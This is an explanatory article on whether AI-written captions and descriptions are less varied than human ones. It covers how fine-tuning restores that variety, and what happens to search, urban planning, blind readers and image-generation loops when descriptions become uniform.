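The ratio *R* is 1 when the model is as varied as people, higher when it is less varied and lower when it is more varied. Suppose 60% of people would write the caption about the quiet street and 40% the one about the bus shelter. Two people would then write the same caption with probability 0.36 + 0.16, or 0.52. If a model writes them 92% and 8% of the time, two of its captions match with probability 0.85, so *R* is about 1.6. The researchers also divide 1 by each probability to get an effective number of choices, which here is 1.9 for people and 1.2 for the model.

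They tested four small models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, on questions from three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for an answer from a list. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, which means their answers were clearly less varied than those of the real respondents. The fourth model's ratio was already close to 1.

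The researchers then fine-tuned the models on real answers. After roughly 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey, including when compared with respondents whose answers were kept out of training. But training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. The model that had started close to 1 rose as high as 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

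The second test used computer programs. Two correct programs are almost never identical, so the researchers measured how similar the programs' structures were instead of counting exact matches. Before fine-tuning, the median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models were less varied than human programmers, and both Qwen models were more varied. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four ratios towards 1.

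Skobelev and colleagues also prove that this has to happen if fine-tuning works well enough. The difference between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. In the caption example, the difference is 0.33 and the limit is 0.61. As the model's probabilities get closer to the human ones, the limit shrinks to 0, so the difference must too.

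An *R* of 1 shows that a model's captions are as varied as people's, but not that it writes each caption as often as people do. If people write the two captions 60% and 40% of the time and a model writes them 40% and 60% of the time, *R* is exactly 1 even though the proportions are reversed.

These results fit the Olmo findings. Fine-tuning on answers from two AI models removed most of the variety, while fine-tuning on answers from thousands of people restored it. The method was similar in both cases, so fine-tuning doesn't in itself narrow the output. In related work on captioning, Ye and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on captions from one language did best at matching new captions from that language, so it had learned what those speakers tend to mention.

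Developers could also set a target for variety. Dierking and colleagues propose a training method that maximizes reward while keeping the shares of different viewpoints close to a chosen target. A second AI model classifies each answer by the viewpoint it expresses. In their tests, the method improved the reward on one cultural value and brought the balance of views on another closer to the target. A developer of captioning software might use it to require that a certain share of descriptions mention something unattractive, though someone would have to choose that share.

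Unlike fine-tuning on survey answers, fine-tuning a model to write like Geograph contributors may lead it to invent local details that it can't get from the photograph, as the older picture-only system did with place names. These inventions would even raise its variety scores. To gain variety without them, the model would also need a map or some other source of local knowledge.

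## Who is affected when descriptions lose variety?

The best-measured harm is in search. People found the right video clip less often when a model had written the captions, although lack of variety may not be the main reason. The harm to planners and blind readers is mostly expected rather than measured. Some readers, however, are better off with uniform descriptions.

### Researchers and planners

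Planners who want to know how residents see a street could ask a model instead of running a survey. Suppose equal numbers of men and women live there, and 80% of the men and 40% of the women feel safe, which makes 60% of residents overall. A model that answers "safe" for both groups matches the majority view, but the planners never learn that most of the women do not feel safe.

Zhao and colleagues used ratings instead of descriptions to test whether models reproduce differences between groups. They had the models from the Geograph comparison score street scenes from 0 to 100 on how safe, lively, wealthy, beautiful, boring and depressing they looked. The human data came from *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities* (Quintana, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a survey that covered streets around the world and recorded participants' gender, age, income and other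 traits. In 81.7% of cases, the models made the same choice for every subgroup, which counts as "flattened". They matched the human difference in 2.2% of cases and reversed it in another 2.2%. The rest fit none of these categories.

These figures may reflect the design of the study more than the models. The prompts printed in the supplement vary only the region or nation of an imagined viewer, and none mentions gender or age. At temperature 0, a model can't separate women's views from men's unless the prompt asks for them. Small random variations would also produce the equal shares of matched and reversed cases.

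The ratings did change when the prompt named a region. In an earlier version of *Large language models perceive cities through a culturally uneven baseline*, each model's largest increase was between 0.388 and 0.582 standard deviations. These increases were mostly in perceived wealth and safety, especially when the imagined viewer came from Sub-Saharan Africa. In the persona experiment by da Silva and colleagues, stated identities also changed how models justified their ratings. So the 81.7% doesn't show that models can't give different answers for different groups. A fair test would have each model rate the same scenes as a woman, a man and people of various ages, then compare the differences with those in the survey.

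The earlier version also gives separate results for gender, age and country. For gender and age, the models reversed the human difference in 2.2% to 11.1% of cases and matched it in at most 7.4%, so at least 81.5% must have been ties. The printed formula counts ties as reversals, but the two shares would then add up to 100%, which they don't. For country, the models reversed the human difference in 23% to 40% of cases and almost never matched it. Random answers would match about as often as they reversed, so either the models consistently misrepresent how people in other countries see streets or the scoring is flawed.

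Models do somewhat better at ranking scenes for people in general. The earlier version compares the models' ratings with those of a separate model trained on human judgements. The rank correlations were 0.59 to 0.64 for beauty and 0.50 to 0.54 for wealth, but only 0.28 to 0.33 for boredom.

A small Montreal study, *Do Vision–Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025), compared seven models with 12 participants from seven community groups, using 100 street images, half of them synthetic. Here too, the models agreed with people more on visible properties than on subjective impressions. Some of this difference is expected, because no single answer can match everyone when people disagree. The study also had fewer than two participants per group on average, too few to establish how the groups differ. But it suggests that planners can rely on a model more for recording what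 is on a street than for judging how the street feels.

Zhao and colleagues warn that planners could mistake a culturally partial description for a neutral one, especially in places whose culture is far from the one the model's defaults resemble. In their main test, the default descriptions were closest to those the models wrote as someone from Europe or Northern America. The pattern was less clear in a check on 100 pictures with 20 narrower regions, where Central America ranked closest on average, ahead of Northern America. The warning is reasonable, but the study didn't track any planning decisions to see whether a model's description made them worse.

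### People searching by description

People often find pictures and videos by searching their descriptions. Someone types what they remember, and a search engine looks for the caption with the most similar meaning. Uniform captions make the right picture or video harder to find. If five clips have identical captions, the search engine can rank them only arbitrarily, and the right clip will come first one time in five.

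*VEGAS* measured how well people's own captions worked as searches for its 332 smart-glasses clips. In each test, the index held one caption per clip. This was either a caption by another person, a random caption from a pool by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6, or the caption from that pool that best fitted where the wearer had looked:

| Caption in the index | Right clip first | Right clip in top five | Right clip in top ten |
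|---|---|---|---|
| Random model caption | 22.4% | 48.4% | 60.3% |
| Model caption chosen by gaze | 23.6% | 52.5% | 64.4% |
| Another person's caption | 30.0% | 58.6% | 70.0% |

Searches put the right clip first only about three-quarters as often with random model captions as with a human index. The drop may not be due to uniformity, because the researchers had shown the human captioners, but not the models, where the wearer was looking. Two people were therefore more likely to describe the same action, while a model might describe something else in the kitchen.

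In support of this explanation, choosing captions by gaze closed 15% of the gap for first place and about 41% of the gap for the top five, even though the captions came from the same pool. The gap could also be smaller for ordinary clips, because the researchers picked clips where gaze mattered. Testing the models with the same gaze marker and instructions that people received would show how much of the gap remains.

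In another test, model descriptions identified pictures better than human captions did. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, took 5,000 MS COCO photographs and used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. For each description, they ranked all 5,000 pictures by fit and recorded the position of the right one. A more specific description fits fewer of the other pictures, so the right one ranks closer to first:

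| Description | Average rank of the right picture |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's own description | 7.9 |
| Details from five human captions, combined by GPT-4o-mini | 12.2 |
| One human caption | 26.8 |
| The same human caption, padded by GPT-4o-mini | 34.2 |

CLIP's training data probably included MS COCO's captions, which would have favoured the human ones, so this is unlikely to explain GPT-4o-mini's lead. GPT-4o-mini's descriptions were much longer than the human captions, but length doesn't explain the result very well either. When Kapur and colleagues told the model to be as concise as possible, its average rank improved by about two places. With a limit of 200 characters, ranks were about ten places worse than with the request for conciseness. The model seems to select details better when it is asked to be concise without a fixed limit.

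The two search tests probably gave different results because people were searching for different things. The MS COCO pictures cover 80 categories of object, so a list of visible objects will usually distinguish a picture of a giraffe from one of a kitchen. The smart-glasses clips came from only 91 recordings of everyday activities, and the searches were for one action within each scene. Model descriptions may therefore work well for finding a picture of a street in a mixed collection but poorly for finding a particular street among fifty similar ones.

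Less varied descriptions can still work well for search if their remaining differences reflect the content of the pictures, as they partly did on Geograph. Distance to centroid can't show this because it doesn't measure whether each description matches its picture.

### Blind and low-vision readers

Blind readers lose more than sighted readers when a photo's description would fit any street. They often can't check whether it left out something a sighted reader can see in the photo, such as a smashed bus shelter.

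Kapur and colleagues also showed 30 participants recruited online pictures with two descriptions each, and found that they preferred specific descriptions to padded ones of similar length. For a photograph of three girls with a games console, the padded text described them as "engaged in the activity of playing a video game together". The specific text added that they were young, sat next to each other and were using Nintendo Wii controllers with wheels. The researchers don't describe the participants as blind or low-vision, and everyone saw the pictures, so this is only indirect evidence about readers who rely on the text.

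In the study, longer human captions tended to be more specific, but GPT-4o-mini's descriptions showed no such trend. A museum or website that asks a model for longer image descriptions may therefore get extra words that don't help readers tell one picture from another.

Descriptions can also be uniform in what they leave out. In *CANVAS*, Nagarajan (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each describe 50 famous artworks for blind and low-vision listeners. The prompt asked for two or three sentences that included colours, textures, mood and atmosphere. Every description mentioned colour. At least 98% of each model's descriptions mentioned mood, but only 16% to 18% used a layout term such as "left" or "foreground", which a listener needs in order to picture where things are.

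The prompt explains much of this pattern, because it asked for colour and mood but not layout, and the models followed it closely. People may also leave out layout unless asked for it. Nagarajan cites earlier research in which curators' carefully written descriptions also lacked explicit spatial information. The counts come from word lists, so they can miss layout expressed in other ways. Broader spatial words, such as "beneath" and "distant", appeared in 42% to 68% of the descriptions.

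Wording varied a lot within each description, with type-token ratios of 0.912 to 0.922 over 25-word windows, but the study didn't compare one model's fifty descriptions with each other.

A uniformly confident tone may be a bigger problem than repeated wording. No model used words of uncertainty such as "seems" or "appears" in more than 10% of its descriptions. Nagarajan cites an earlier study in which blind people trusted confident-sounding captions too much. A listener could therefore mistake a model's guess about a painted figure's feelings for something plainly visible. Nagarajan's study did not test whether the descriptions were accurate or useful to blind listeners, so it is unknown whether this happened.

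Without a model, a work often gets no description. The models' 150 narrated descriptions cost $5.10 in total, or about 3 cents each, while Nagarajan estimates that writing and narrating one by hand would cost $27 to $40. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the manual estimate includes human review, which the models' text didn't get, and two of the models were free to use during the study. Still, a museum with thousands of undescribed works could afford first drafts for all of them and spend its money on checking them.

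Readers also want different amounts of detail. Earlier research cited in *CANVAS* found that blind and low-vision people varied widely in how they rated model descriptions for detail and conciseness. One solution is to give everyone the same short description first, then let each reader ask about layout, technique or history. This would serve different readers while keeping the opening descriptions predictable.

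### Systems that use generated descriptions

Programs also use descriptions, and any details lost in a description are missing from whatever the program produces. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, tested what happens when this repeats. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, made a picture from a written prompt. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described the picture in at most 50 words, and Stable Diffusion XL made the next picture from that description. Each loop ran for 100 rounds, with 100 starting prompts at each of seven temperatures.

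One run began with a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal. The first picture showed a man, possibly a politician, in front of a newspaper. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, and the run ended with a luxurious room decorated in red. Across all 700 runs, the researchers identified 12 recurring themes, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and grand interiors. Raising the temperature made the descriptions change more from round to round, but the runs still arrived at the same themes.

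Small losses in each round can add up to a large one. If each round has an 80% chance of preserving any given detail, about 11% of details survive ten rounds and about 1% survive twenty. The image generator fills the gaps, probably with things that were common in its training pictures. Some losses are unavoidable because no picture can show, for example, that a peace deal is fragile.

The abstract's claim that all runs reached "nearly identical visuals" is too strong. The researchers' clustering method required them to choose the number of themes. They chose 12 for all the runs together, but 14 to 20 when they analysed each temperature separately. Some themes are also very broad, such as natural landscapes and animals with dramatic lighting. The starting prompts had an average pairwise distance of about 0.90, so calculating the same figure for the final descriptions would directly show how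 much variety the loops lost.

The instructions may have encouraged some of the themes. LLaVA had to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms", which probably favours scenes like stormy lighthouses over ones like bus shelters. The 50-word limit also forced it to leave things out. The models are old, although Hintze and colleagues saw similar clusters with other combinations of four image generators and four describing models.

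Across those combinations, the choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variance in how much the text changed from one round to the next, while the choice of image generator explained 0.2%. About 85% of the variance was unrelated to either choice. The measure covers only the size of each change, so it doesn't establish that the describing models made the pictures generic.

Hintze and colleagues discuss similar experiments with people, from the 1930s onwards, in which each person passed on a story or picture from memory to the next, and the content moved towards what people already expected. They suggest that the models' loops lose more variety than human chains do, but no people took part in the experiment with the models. Testing this would require a chain of people describing and redrawing the same pictures.

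*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports that a similar loop settled within a few rounds, with the similarity between successive images generally above 0.75 from the second round onward. This doesn't show that different chains of images became alike, because a loop that kept reproducing its starting picture perfectly would have a similarity of 1.

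Many developers train image generators on model-written captions. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) presents a training set of 103.8 million images, most of them from the web. Web captions are often short or unrelated to the picture, and research cited in the paper found that richer captions improve image generators. The original caption for a textbook diagram of a plant named only the three basic organs, while one model's new caption also mentioned the flower, taproot, root hairs and brown soil.

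Aubin and colleagues also warn against using only one captioning model. An image generator learns to respond to the kind of caption it was trained on, so it may do worse when users write differently. They therefore used four models, one for short captions that resemble users' prompts and three for long ones. This adds variety in length and style, but the captions may still have a lot in common, like the YouTube comments that Tripto and colleagues collected from several models.

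About 13.8 million of the images, or 13%, are themselves AI-generated, and some of their prompts came from the new captions. The dataset therefore contains one round of a loop like the one Hintze and colleagues studied. In tests so far, adding a moderate amount of these images helped an image generator follow its prompts. The generator could still lose variety, since it can follow prompts well and produce similar pictures. Hintze and colleagues cite research in which models trained repeatedly on generated data lost the rarer kinds of content. That danger is smaller here because most of the pictures are real, so narrow captions affect how the generator links words to pictures more than which pictures it learns from.

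### When uniform descriptions are better

Variety isn't always desirable. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a survey of research on variety in model output, argues that its value depends on the aim of the task:

| Aim | Usually better | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Uniform answers | Invented or contradictory facts |
| Safety | Uniform answers | Harmful exceptions |
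| Usefulness and creativity | Varied answers | Repetitive ideas |
| Fair representation | Varied answers | Missing or stereotyped groups |

A single task can have several of these aims. In the survey's example, a person asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The answer should be consistent about dangerous doses but offer a range of treatments. Similarly, any description of the wet street that mentions the bus shelter should describe it as smashed, but descriptions can reasonably differ in whether they include the former bakery, the vans or the church.

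Variety can also be useful at one level and harmful at another. Dhingra notes in a survey that factual tasks can tolerate different wording if the meaning stays the same. In conversation, different users may need different answers, but each user expects the model to stay consistent with their preferences. The survey classifies aims but doesn't measure how much variety any particular task needs.

Accessibility is a practical reason for uniform structure. Nagarajan recommends that artwork descriptions always cover the same points: what the work is, where things are in it, what it is made of, and its mood and possible meanings. Listeners would then know what to expect, and staff could easily spot a description that leaves out the layout. Nagarajan also recommends keeping the voice and pace the same across a collection, so that listeners notice differences between the works rather than in the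 delivery.

Such a format would lower DISTINCT-2 even if every description were specific. Suppose a thousand descriptions start with the same ten words and end with five words that produce new bigrams each time. Each description has 14 bigrams, nine of which they all share. The set has 5,009 different bigrams out of 14,000, so its DISTINCT-2 is 0.36, which is within the models' range on Geograph. A low score is therefore a poor reason to reject descriptions that follow a fixed format. A ranking test like the one by Kapur and colleagues would be a better check of whether each description identifies its picture.

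The case for uniform wording doesn't justify a uniformly favourable tone. An accurate description of a neglected street has to mention the neglect, and a reader who can't see the street has no other way to learn about it. Consistent descriptions would help that reader only if "well kept" were used for well-kept streets and no others.
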